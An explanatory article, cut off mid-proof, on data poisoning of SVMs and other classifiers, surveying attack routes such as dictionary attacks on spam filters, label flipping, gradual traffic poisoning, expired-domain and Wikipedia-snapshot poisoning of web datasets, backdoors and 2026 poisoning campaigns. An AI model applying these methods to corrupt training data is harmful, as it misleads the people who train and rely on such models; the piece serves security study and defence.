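# Data poisoning of linear and kernel classifiers, and why learning from untrusted data needs its own defences

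## What is a poisoning attack, and which classifiers are meant here?

A poisoning attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's training data, made so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker wants. The attacker only needs a way to get some chosen examples into the training data, not access to the model's code or the computer it runs on. The idea developed in computer security. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST.

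Researchers first worked out poisoning attacks in detail on linear and kernel classifiers, especially the support vector machine (SVM). *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) lists SVMs among the most popular techniques for detecting malware, network intrusions and spam. Linear and kernel classifiers are small by today's standards, and simple enough that one can calculate how a single bad example changes the trained model.

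### A spam filter and its training set

A mail provider might retrain its spam filter every week on its users' mail. Each message in the training set is an example made up of features and a label. The features are numbers that describe the message, such as a 1 or a 0 for each of 10,000 words, depending on whether the word occurs. The label is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and it comes from users who press the spam button or from the provider's staff. With n messages, the training set is the list (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x stands for the features and y for the label. A learning algorithm uses this list to produce a classifier, a rule that predicts the label of a new message. The provider cares about the test error, which is the share of messages outside the training set that the classifier labels wrongly.

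Nobody can measure the error on next week's mail in advance, so the algorithm minimises errors on past mail instead. This is justified only under an assumption, usually that each training example is an independent draw from one unknown distribution P over messages and labels, and that future messages come from the same P. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call the second half of this assumption stationarity, and treat the whole problem of secure learning as a matter of what happens when it fails. Cross-validation, the routine check in which an engineer holds back part of the training data for testing, also relies on stationarity.

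An attacker breaks the assumption in the training data. Mail written to mislead the filter does not come from P, so the training and test distributions differ. The training examples are also no longer independent, because the attacker can choose each poisoned example based on the rest of the training set. In the SVM experiments that Biggio and colleagues describe, each attack point depended on the current training data, including the attack points already added. Learning theory models one version of this as malicious noise, in which each example has a fixed probability of being replaced by an adversary. The clean data, which the attacker has not touched, are still drawn from P, and in most poisoning attacks the test mail is too. The damage therefore falls on ordinary mail, and the provider may not notice it in cross-validation, because the held-out messages come from the same poisoned pool.

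### The linear classifier and the SVM

A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and an offset, and predicts by the sign of the result:

f(x) = w·x + b, with prediction +1 if f(x) ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise.

In the spam filter, a word like "cheap" would get a positive weight and a colleague's name a negative one. The points where f(x) = 0 form a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, between the two classes. The weight vector w determines the boundary's direction, and b determines its displacement.

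Many hyperplanes may separate the same messages about equally well. An SVM chooses among them with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). The product y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the distance from the boundary. A message with a product of 2 costs nothing. At 0.4 the prediction is still right, but only narrowly, and the loss is 0.6. At −3 the loss is 4. Training then means solving

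minimise ½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) over w and b.

The first term keeps the weights small. The margin is the strip where f(x) lies between −1 and +1. It extends 1/‖w‖ to either side of the boundary, so smaller weights make it wider. The constant C sets the penalty for examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary.

Many papers write the same problem as minimizing (λ/2)‖w‖² plus the mean hinge loss, rather than the sum. Dividing by λ gives back the first form, with C = 1/(λn). For 1,000 examples and λ = 0.01, C is 0.1. The choice of form matters when an attacker adds examples, because fixing λ reduces the weight of each example's loss relative to the ‖w‖² term as the training set grows, while fixing C keeps that weight constant.

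The solution also has a second description, which comes from the so-called dual problem and is the more useful one for poisoning:

w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ φ(xᵢ), with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C for every i, and Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0.

For a linear SVM, φ(x) is just x; kernels, covered below, change its meaning. In the formula, the weight vector is a weighted sum of the training examples, and each example's multiplier αᵢ is at most C.

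Training points fall into three kinds according to their multipliers α. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) calls them reserve points, margin support vectors and error support vectors. A reserve point has α = 0 and lies on the correct side of the boundary, beyond the margin. With C fixed, one could delete it without changing the classifier. A margin support vector has α strictly between 0 and C and lies on the edge of the margin. An error support vector has α = C, the maximum, and lies inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary.

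Six invented messages with one feature, the number of sales words, are enough to produce all of them. With C = ½, the optimal SVM is f(x) = ½x − 2, so the boundary is at four sales words.

| Sales words | Label | y·f(x) | Hinge loss | α | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | legitimate | 2 | 0 | 0 | reserve point |
| 2 | legitimate | 1 | 0 | 3/8 | margin support vector |
| 5 | spam | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | error support vector |
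| 6 | spam | 1 | 0 | 3/8 | margin support vector |
| 7 | legitimate | −1.5 | 2.5 | 1/2 | error support vector |
| 8 | spam | 2 | 0 | 0 | reserve point |

The name "error support vector" is slightly misleading, because the filter classifies the message with five sales words correctly, though with too small a margin. The message with seven is a real error. It could be an honest receipt from a shop or spam whose label an attacker has changed, but the training calculation is the same in both cases. If it were labelled "spam", the boundary would lie at 3.5 sales words rather than 4.

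### Kernels

A flat boundary is too crude for some data. One remedy is to expand each x into a longer vector φ(x), say by adding the products of all pairs of features, and to train the linear SVM on the expanded vectors. The boundary is then flat in the expanded space and curved in the original one. The expansion can be enormous. Fortunately both training and prediction need only inner products between expanded vectors, and a kernel is a function K(x, z) that gives φ(x)·φ(z) directly, without anybody computing φ. The classifier becomes

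f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b.

To score a new message, the filter computes its similarity to each training message, multiplies that similarity by the training message's α and label, and adds up the results. Reserve points contribute nothing to the sum.

Two kernels matter most in the literature on poisoning. The linear kernel, K(x, z) = x·z, gives the plain linear SVM. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), where γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance; Biggio and colleagues write γ/2 where others write γ. With γ = 1, the similarity is 1 for identical points, about 0.37 at distance 1 and under 0.02 at distance 2. A training example in an RBF classifier therefore mainly affects the scores of nearby points, and it never changes any score by more than its α. The linear kernel has no such limit, so a message with extreme feature values can strongly affect the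 scores of messages quite unlike it.

Kernels also make the attacker's task harder. A spammer can write e-mails but cannot directly choose a point φ(x) in the expanded space, and some points there may not correspond to any e-mail. Biggio and colleagues emphasized this in 2012, noting that earlier attacks on non-linear methods had constructed their points in the expanded space, to which a real attacker has no practical access. The attacker is also limited in the original space. The feasible set is the collection of inputs that an attacker can submit without rejection, and for a mail filter it excludes, at the very least, any vector with a fractional word count.

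### What the attacker wants, can change and knows

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, calling a classifier "secure" has no definite meaning. Much of the vocabulary for learning systems comes from Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) and a fuller version that appeared in 2010. They first distinguish causative attacks, which influence the training data and include poisoning, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and exploit the finished model's mistakes. A spammer who writes "che4p" to get past a deployed filter is mounting an exploratory attack, now usually called evasion.

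In practice the two kinds of attack are linked. The provider's natural response to "che4p" is to retrain the filter on newly collected spam, but this lets spammers supply some of its training data. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that continual retraining may make causative attacks simpler, and that gradual ones may be hard to detect.

The taxonomy has two further axes. The first separates integrity attacks, which get hostile input accepted, from availability attacks, which make the system useless to its legitimate users, usually by causing it to block what it should let through. The second separates attacks on one particular input from attacks on a broad class of inputs. Barreno and colleagues illustrate the combinations with a spam filter. In one scenario, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends an innocent message with the same words: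 "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur can't distinguish the two. If the provider labels the innocent message as legitimate and retrains the filter, the later spam is more likely to get through. The spammer has to make sure that the retraining happens before the campaign starts, and words that strongly indicate spam, such as "Viagra", make the trick harder.

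In another scenario, the attacker wants the filter to block legitimate mail, so they send messages that contain obvious spam and many ordinary words. The provider correctly labels these messages as spam, and after retraining, the filter treats the ordinary words as signs of spam.

More recent work mostly sorts poisoning attacks by goal into three groups. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, defines them as follows. An indiscriminate attack raises the error on test data in general. A targeted attack changes the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the spammer gets messages with an odd string of characters into the training set under the label "legitimate", and later puts the same string into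 every piece of spam. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a backdoor requires control over test inputs as well as training data, because someone has to insert the trigger at test time. In the older taxonomy, "indiscriminate" has a looser meaning that also covers a spammer who wants any one of several messages to get through, which need not raise the general error much.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. A label flip changes only the label of a genuine message, as when a group of users agree to press "not spam" on real spam. An injected example is a new message, with features the attacker chooses, added to the training set. The attacker may also alter the features of existing examples, perhaps so slightly that a person checking them would still agree with the label. When experts label the data by hand, Barreno and colleagues think it is sometimes safe to assume that the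 attacker has no control over labels. But the message full of ordinary words can do harm even when it is labelled correctly. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) mentions a variant that exploits automatic labelling. The attacker sends innocent-looking mail from a blacklisted address, the system marks it as spam because of the address, and the filter trains on the innocent-looking text.

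An attacker who controls the entire training set can teach the filter almost anything, so the interesting cases are those where the attacker controls far less. The poisoning rate is the share of poisoned examples in the whole training set. If 30 of 1,000 training messages are injected, the rate is 3 per cent. Some papers divide by the number of clean examples instead, so a rate they report as 30 per cent is about 23 per cent of the whole set. Cinà and colleagues class attacks that need a rate of up to 10 per cent as small and those that need up to 30 per cent as medium, though even a small attack on a large mail provider could require a great many messages.

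The attacker's assumed knowledge is the part of the threat model that people tend to find least believable. Biggio and colleagues divide it into five parts: the training set, the features, the learning algorithm, the learned weights, and any feedback from the deployed classifier. Many attack papers grant the attacker nearly all of it. Few spammers have a copy of the provider's training data, and Biggio and colleagues concede in their 2012 paper that the assumption is generally unrealistic. There are two decent reasons to make it anyway. It gives the worst case, which a defender wants to know. Also, an attacker who lacks the real training set can often gather a substitute from the same distribution, compute the attack on a model trained on the substitute, and use it against the real one. For mail, the substitute takes little more than the contents of a few busy inboxes. According to Cinà and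 colleagues, such transfers succeed with high probability under fairly mild conditions.

An attacker with full knowledge also knows which filter or correction the provider applies to the training data, and an adaptive attacker designs the attack around it. A provider can try to keep its defences secret, but Biggio and colleagues regard secrecy as a supplement to security at best, because the protection ends once the secret is out.

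### Why these classifiers are the test case

SVM training is a convex problem, so every local minimum of its objective is a global minimum, and the weights w that minimise it are unique. The training set therefore determines the classifier, both before and after somebody adds one message. In a neural network, the result of training also depends on the random starting point and the order of the examples.

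Cauwenberghs and Poggio turned this into an algorithm in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*. It adds one example to a trained SVM, or removes one, and computes the new exact solution in a series of analytic steps without retraining from scratch. Between steps, while every example keeps its kind (reserve, margin or error), the multipliers change smoothly. An attacker can use the same equations to predict how the classifier will respond to a particular bad example, as Biggio, Nelson and Laskov did in 2012.

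Their paper later won ICML's *Test of Time Award* (2022), which the International Conference on Machine Learning gives to a paper from ten years earlier. The committee credited it with starting the thorough study of the problem, as AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022) reports. Biggio said at the ceremony that earlier attacks had dealt with simple models, and that the team wanted to know whether a model closer to the state of the art was also vulnerable. They picked SVMs because the theory was solid and the method was popular. Training an SVM is a convex problem. Finding where a bad example would raise the test error most is much harder, because the error, as a function of the example's position, has many separate peaks.

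## How does hostile data get into a training set?

The 2012 attack on SVMs assumes a powerful attacker, who can add an example with any features and any label. Whether anyone can do this depends on how the victim collects training data, and the common collection methods give attackers quite different powers.

| Route | What the attacker chooses | Where the label comes from | What the collector typically checks |
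|---|---|---|---|
| Mail and user reports | the text of a message and the time of sending | the recipient or the provider's staff | little beyond the label |
| Honeypots and malware collections | the whole file or connection, and its timing | the place where the sample arrived, or other security tools | whether other tools recognise the sample |
| Crowdsourced labels | the label only | the attacker, as one of several paid workers | agreement between workers, questions with known answers |
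| Network traffic | extra traffic and its timing | nowhere: all training traffic counts as normal | whether the current detector raises an alarm |
| Web pages | the content at an address, sometimes only for minutes | for images, often a caption saved earlier | often nothing |

### Mail that retrains the filter

A spam filter takes in data from strangers by design. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, exploited this to attack SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, say every week, on all its users' mail. The attacker could write any message body but had little control over the headers, and every attack message entered the training set labelled as spam.

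Changing the retraining routine doesn't reliably keep attack messages out. If the organisation trains on all its mail, it will train on the attack messages too. If its staff label a training set by hand, they will correctly label the attack messages as spam, but the messages will still be in the set. If it trains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker can try to write messages that the current filter gets wrong. Nelson and colleagues left out one obvious obstacle, a person who reads through the training data and deletes whatever looks odd.

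SpamBayes is not an SVM, but it is a fairly close relative of the linear classifier. It gives every word a spam score and judges a message by adding up logarithms of the scores of its most telling words, at most 150 of them. Apart from some smoothing for rare words, the score of a word is

s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. Take an invented training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, in which "quarterly" occurs in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, which counts in a message's favour. Now 101 attack messages arrive, all containing "quarterly" and all labelled spam, and the score rises to 0.68. A very common word hardly moves. If it occurs in 300 spam and 2,000 legitimate messages, the same attack takes its score from 0.13 to 0.16. The attack works mainly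 through the less common words, and ordinary mail has plenty of those.

SpamBayes scores each word independently, so an attacker loses nothing by adding more words to a message. For an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail, the ideal message would contain every possible word. Nelson and colleagues approximated this with the 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary, and in a second version with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups.

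They tested these "dictionary attacks" on a public collection of 92,189 e-mails, built around mail from the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. In the Usenet version, 101 attack messages, or 1 per cent of the training data, made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. The spelling dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings that people use.

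Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 1 per cent understates the size of the attack, because it counts messages rather than words. At a rate of 2 per cent, the Usenet messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set. E-mails of 90,000 words would be hard to miss for a provider that checked message length. The attacker could send shorter messages made of more frequent words, but the attack would be somewhat less effective.

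The same paper describes a targeted attack that needs far less text. The attacker wants the filter to block one particular message, such as a rival's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing words likely to appear in it, such as the names of the rival, its products and its employees. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 legitimate messages, using an inbox of 5,000. Sending 300 attack messages with only 30 per cent of the target's words guessed changed the filter's classification of 60 per cent of the targets. (They describe the 300 messages as 16 per cent of the original training mail, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6 per cent.) With 100 messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32 per cent of the time. This attack is also harder to notice, since most other mail still arrives, and it got past an early defence, "reject on negative impact", that had caught every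 dictionary message.

### The label problem

In both attacks on SpamBayes, the attacker wants the label that an honest victim would give. In the SVM attack, the attacker must also control the label, because the attack starts by copying an example from one class and giving it the label of the other. Biggio and colleagues called the assumption that an attacker can do this "an important practical limitation" of their method. They gave the example of a spam filter, where a spammer can send any message but the reader decides whether to label it spam.

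A spammer who wants an advertisement for pills accepted would want its features in the training set under the label "legitimate", but few readers will give the advertisement that label. The spammer can instead send an innocent message like the one about watches in the previous section. Biggio and colleagues treated the need to fool the reader as an extra constraint on the attack, but left open how to include that constraint in the computation and how to turn the computed feature values into a real object. The second step is easy with images of handwritten digits, whose features are the pixels, but may be impossible with e-mail.

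An attacker who can only send mail can get legitimate mail blocked much more easily than they can get spam accepted. This changes if the attacker also controls some of the receiving accounts. A spammer with many accounts can send spam to them and mark it "not spam", so flipping labels costs only the price of the accounts. The provider can make this attack more expensive, but not rule it out, by giving less weight to new accounts or to accounts that always agree with each other.

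SVM experiments that let the attacker choose labels freely therefore show a worst case for mail filtering. Their results are more realistic wherever strangers can supply labels as well as examples.

### Honeypots and paid labellers

A honeypot is a decoy computer that its owner leaves open to attack to collect samples of what attackers send. Biggio and colleagues mention honeypots and web-based malware repositories as places where an attacker could slip poisoned examples into a security product's training data. The attacker decides what each sample contains and when to send it. Samples that arrive at a honeypot are labelled malicious because honest users have no reason to contact a decoy.

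An attacker can exploit this presumption of guilt. Nelson and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Chung and Mok on Autograph, a system that wrote rules for blocking computer worms. The attacking machine first sent traffic that made Autograph treat it as suspicious, and then sent traffic resembling legitimate requests. From that traffic, Autograph derived rules that blocked legitimate users. As with the dictionary attack, the attacker got harmless features labelled as hostile. Getting malware labelled as harmless is harder by this route, because nobody collects examples of harmless software from a decoy.

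A hostile worker on a crowdsourcing site can flip labels but cannot inject examples, because the customer supplies genuine images or sentences and pays strangers only to label them. Customers commonly give each item to several workers and take the majority answer. Suppose that three workers label each item, that a tenth of all workers are hostile and act together, and that the rest answer correctly. If items are assigned at random, hostile workers will be in the majority on just under 3 per cent of them. If workers can choose their own items, the same group can all label the items it wants to corrupt and win every vote on them. Test questions with known answers don't help much against a worker who mislabels only a few chosen items, unless those items happen to include test questions.

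### Traffic that shifts a little each week

A network attack detector often trains on unlabelled traffic, so an attacker has no labels to corrupt. The detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when new traffic deviates too far. Normal traffic changes over months, so the operator has to retrain the detector on recent traffic, and anyone who can send traffic can add to the training data.

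Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied a detector of this kind for backbone networks. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on a network's links tends to rise and fall together, so a few shared patterns account for most of the variation. The detector treats these patterns as normal and measures the variation they don't account for. If someone floods one route with traffic to knock a service offline, the flood doesn't fit the patterns, so this measurement rises and triggers an alarm.

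The attacker prepares for the flood during the training period by sending junk traffic, or "chaff", along the route the flood will take. The chaff makes traffic on that route vary more. PCA's normal patterns are the ones that capture the most variation, so one of them shifts towards the route. The later flood then looks mostly like normal variation, and the remainder stays small. The attacker controls only part of the features, since they can add traffic but cannot remove anybody else's.

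The group had published its first measurements in 2008. Each week of data consisted of 2,016 readings, one every five minutes, for each of 54 links. Trained on clean data, the detector missed 4 per cent of floods. An attacker who could watch the traffic where the route began added more chaff when traffic was already heavy. Adding 4 per cent on average to the traffic along the route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10 per cent raised it to 24 per cent.

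A sudden jump in traffic might set off the current detector, and the operator might then leave that week out of the training data. The gradual version of the attack, which the group named Boiling Frog, avoids this by adding a little more chaff each retraining period. Each new detector is trained on slightly poisoned traffic, so it tolerates slightly more the following week. In the 2008 experiments, an increase of 5 per cent a week for three weeks gave a flood a 50 per cent chance of passing unnoticed.

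An operator can limit gradual poisoning. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* is a mathematical treatment of a simpler detector, which keeps a running centre of the normal data and flags anything too far from it. An attacker who can contribute unlimited data can move the centre anywhere. The attack becomes much harder if the operator caps the attacker's share of the training traffic or monitors the rate of false alarms. Monitoring false alarms works because the detector starts to flag honest traffic once the centre has moved far from it. To enforce the cap, the operator must know at least roughly which traffic comes from the same attacker, and that may be the harder part.

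### Expired domains and encyclopaedia snapshots

The largest training sets come from the web, where anyone can publish. Research on poisoning them long assumed that the attacker's data would end up in the set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could make sure that it does.

The first, split-view poisoning, exploits the way curators publish image collections. LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, is published as a list of web addresses and captions, and everyone who wants to train on it downloads the images from the original sites. The larger LAION-5B works the same way. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that when someone found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal, one of the set's creators replied that the curators did not host the images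 and that the hosting website was responsible.

The content at a web address can change after the curator has looked at it. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone who then buys one can serve any image they like to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten collections, from two data centres, in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as buyable if it no longer existed and a registrar offered it for sale. They calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for 60 dollars a year. A budget of 1,000 dollars would have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of the least exposed collection and 0.61 per cent of the most exposed one (these figures are from the paper's table; its text gives a slightly higher range). Older collections were generally more exposed,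 but new ones were vulnerable too. When COYO-700M was released, the domains hosting 0.1 per cent of its images were already for sale for under 1,000 dollars in total, because collecting the images had taken nearly a year.

An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the collection. To check, the team bought six domains from each collection, logged the requests for images and sent back only "not found" messages. They counted a download only if one internet address asked for at least 90 per cent of the images on those domains and made few other requests. Over six months they found more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

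The buyer of a domain controls the image but not its label, which is the caption stored in the published list. The buyer can, however, choose domains whose captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They picked images with useful captions that an attacker could have controlled for 1,000 dollars, replaced 1,000 of them, or 0.00025 per cent of the data, and trained a model that matches images to text. The attack gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label in 60 per cent of trials, and made an image filter treat a chosen picture as indecent in over 90 per cent.

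The second method, frontrunning, requires control of a page for only minutes or hours. Many language datasets include Wikipedia, generally taken from official snapshots rather than the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but an edit present when the snapshot program reaches the page stays in that snapshot permanently. The program copied English Wikipedia twice a month, working through the articles in order at a nearly constant speed. Carlini and colleagues could use the previous snapshot to predict when the program would reach a given article, mostly to within about half an hour.

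They then measured how long bad edits survived, using 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history. About 32 per cent of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. Combining the two results, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles in a snapshot. For other languages the figure ranged from about 1 to 25 per cent, with a median of 8.2. The team calculated these figures without making any edits, and assumed that Wikipedia would not block an account that was vandalising thousands of articles. An attacker targeting only a dozen articles would be much less likely to be blocked.

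Some of these gaps have closed. After the team told the curators about them, six of the image collections began to publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes completely if the file changes at all. The team also added an option to check the hashes to the most popular download tool. This stops split-view poisoning for anyone who uses it, but it also rejects many harmless images, because websites often resize and recompress pictures. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. Three large collections that appeared after the first version of the paper came without hashes.

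For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that it could include moderators' corrections. They estimated that a one-day wait would raise the share of vandalism caught from about 50 to 90 per cent. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report a change to the procedure. Neither remedy works for a general crawl of the web, which has no moderator and no trusted original to compare with. An attacker there can put up their own page, without any trick involving domains or timing, and hope that the crawler visits it and that the model's developer doesn't filter it out.

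### Real attacks and declared campaigns

All the effects on trained models described so far come from researchers' experiments. Public evidence that anybody has poisoned a deployed classifier is rare. In slides for a talk, Carlini (2023) wrote that there were still "almost no 'real' attacks" after about 6,000 papers on attacking machine learning. He blamed the habit of studying what an attack could do without asking whether anyone could carry it out.

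Carlini and colleagues also looked for real cases of split-view poisoning by searching two image collections for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In the smaller collection they found one match, a domain owned by a domain-name dealer who answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, though they examined only a sample of the domains with altered images. The curators of LAION-5B withdrew that dataset in December 2023 because the linked images included child sexual abuse material, not because of poisoning, and reissued a cleaned version in August 2024.

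Only a handful of poisoning cases have become public after two decades of research, and sceptics rightly point out that one would expect more if poisoning were easy and profitable. This may be partly because evasion is simpler. A spammer who can rewrite a message until it gets through has little reason to spend weeks corrupting the filter. But a lack of public cases is weaker evidence that attacks are rare for poisoning than for most other kinds of attack. A mail provider whose filter gets worse may never find out why, and has little reason to publish the answer if it does.

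In 2026 some people began announcing that they were poisoning data. Poison Fountain, a project that started in January, asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted text. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this text is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers say that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and a source told the news site The Register that members work for large American AI companies. The organisers control the text and its timing, but not what happens after it is collected. Landymore notes that nobody yet knows how many sites will join or how easily the companies can filter the material out, so the project is so far evidence of intent to poison training data, not of success.

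Artists can use a gentler tool called Nightshade, which slightly alters a picture before they post it so that a model trained on the picture learns the wrong thing about what it shows. They usually want to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* places Nightshade within the same movement and explains that filtering training data makes commercial models hard to poison. Artists have no practical way to find out whether an altered picture reached a commercial model's training set or had any effect on the model.

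Poisoning has already worked against AI search summaries. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group that was created in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Misinformation groups of this kind once got a claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into the AI summary of the search engine DuckDuckGo. Wilkowski (2026) recounts in *AI poisoning* that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, still included an invented cat in February, one that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. He accepts that people can manipulate such systems but doubts that this amounts to resistance against the companies that build them.

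Neither case shows that anybody poisoned a training set. A search summary is made by fetching web pages when the user asks a question and having a language model condense them. A false page can therefore affect the answer within hours, without any training, and the error may disappear once the page does. The same uncertainty arises with networks of websites that publish falsehoods for chatbots to pick up, because a chatbot that repeats one of their stories may have learned it in training or just retrieved it from the web. To tell which happened, one would have to ask the same question with web search switched off, and compare a model trained before the false pages appeared with one trained afterwards.

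## Why does tolerance of random noise not protect against chosen errors?

Training labels contain mistakes even without an attacker, because users press the wrong button and staff misfile mail. According to learning theory, a learner can overcome these mistakes if they are random, even when 40 per cent of the labels are wrong. This result depends on the errors being spread evenly over all messages, so it doesn't imply that a filter which survives 40 per cent of random errors will barely be affected by an attacker who controls 3 per cent of its data.

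### Random label noise

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced the standard model of random label noise, in which each example's correct label is flipped with the same probability η, whatever the example. The paper illustrates this with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers. A search occasionally misses contraband, or finds some that somebody has hidden in an honest traveller's luggage. The model gives every traveller the same chance of being mislabelled.

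Suppose that a classifier mislabels a share e of clean messages. It disagrees with a noisy label in two cases. Either the classifier is wrong and the label is right, which has probability e(1 − η), or the classifier is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)η. Adding these gives

noisy error = η + (1 − 2η) × e.

At η = 0.3, a classifier with a true error of 5 per cent has a measured error of 32 per cent on the noisy labels, and one with a true error of 20 per cent has 38 per cent. The better classifier has the lower measured error at every η below one half. A learner that picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels will therefore pick a good one, if it has enough messages to measure the difference.

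If a training set contains ten copies of each message and random noise flips 30 per cent of the labels, three of the ten copies will have the wrong label on average. Each of these can be paired with a correctly labelled copy. Every classifier gets exactly one message in each pair wrong, so the pairs don't affect which classifier makes the fewest errors. That depends on the other four copies, which are all labelled correctly. The noise wastes much of the data, but it doesn't push the learner towards any particular classifier.

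More data can make up for random noise. The noise shrinks the gap between the two classifiers above from 15 percentage points to 6, which chance can easily hide in a sample of 100 messages but hardly ever in 10,000. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that, up to logarithmic factors, a learner that minimises disagreements with the training labels needs on the order of d/(εΔ²) examples to reach error ε at a noise rate of ½ − Δ. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is, which for linear classifiers is the number of features plus one. Going from 30 to 45 per cent noise cuts Δ from 0.2 to 0.05, so the learner needs about 16 times as much data. The labels carry some information until the noise rate reaches one half.

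The learner does not need to know the noise rate η in advance. If the family contains the correct rule, that rule disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η, and every other rule disagrees at least as often. Angluin and Laird could therefore estimate η from the lowest disagreement rate in the family.

### Errors concentrated on one kind of message

All of this requires the noise rate η to be the same for every message, and Angluin and Laird give a small example of what can go wrong when it isn't. In a mail version of their example, every message is spam, 10 per cent of it type A and 90 per cent type B. The labels are wrong on 60 per cent of type A and 48 per cent of type B, which is 49.2 per cent overall and still below one half. The correct rule, "everything is spam", therefore disagrees with 49.2 per cent of the labels, while the rule "only type B is spam" disagrees with 47.2 per cent.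 A learner that minimises disagreements favours the wrong rule, and more data makes it more likely to choose that rule.

The wrong rule fits better whenever more than half of the labels on type A are wrong, even if there are no errors on type B. Without the type B errors, the overall noise rate falls to 6 per cent, so the correct rule disagrees with 6 per cent of the labels and the wrong rule with 4 per cent.

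An attacker can deliberately concentrate errors on one type of message. In the model called adversarial label noise, the features stay genuine and the attacker chooses which labels to flip, up to a share η of the whole set. Hostile crowd workers who choose which items they label are attackers of this kind. If a type of message makes up 10 per cent of the mail, an attacker who flips slightly more than 5 per cent of all labels can make most of the labels on that type wrong. This reverses the classifier's decision on that type if the classifier can treat it separately. The same number of random flips would leave about 95 per cent of the labels on that type correct.

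### The limit for malicious noise

Label flips change only the labels, but a spammer writes whole messages and so controls the features too. In 1985 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model for this, now called malicious noise. Each training example is clean with probability 1 − η, and with probability η the attacker supplies it, choosing both its features and its label. The attacker knows the correct rule, the distribution of clean data and the internal state of the learner, and has unlimited computing power, but can't choose which examples to replace. A spammer is in roughly this position, able to add mail to the training set but not to delete anybody else's.

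Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out how high η can be before learning becomes impossible. They require an error below ε on each class separately, so the filter must be accurate on both spam and legitimate mail, whatever the distribution of clean data. Their first theorem is that no learner can guarantee this once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), however much data and computing time it has. If ε is 10 per cent, the limit on η is about 9.1 per cent.

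The proof needs only two candidate rules, which can be linear spam filters, and four kinds of message, which Kearns and Li call u, v, w and x. In world 1, a message is spam exactly when it contains "cheap", and in world 2, exactly when it contains "urgent". Messages of kind v contain both words and are spam in both worlds, while messages of kind x contain neither and are legitimate in both. Messages of kind u contain only "cheap" and messages of kind w contain only "urgent", so their correct labels depend on the world.

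Clean mail rarely contains u or w. In world 1, a share ε of the spam is u and the rest is v, while a share ε of the legitimate mail is w and the rest is x. World 2 is the same with u and w exchanged. The attacker imitates the other world. In world 1, they insert w with the label "spam" and u with the label "legitimate", and in world 2 they swap these labels.

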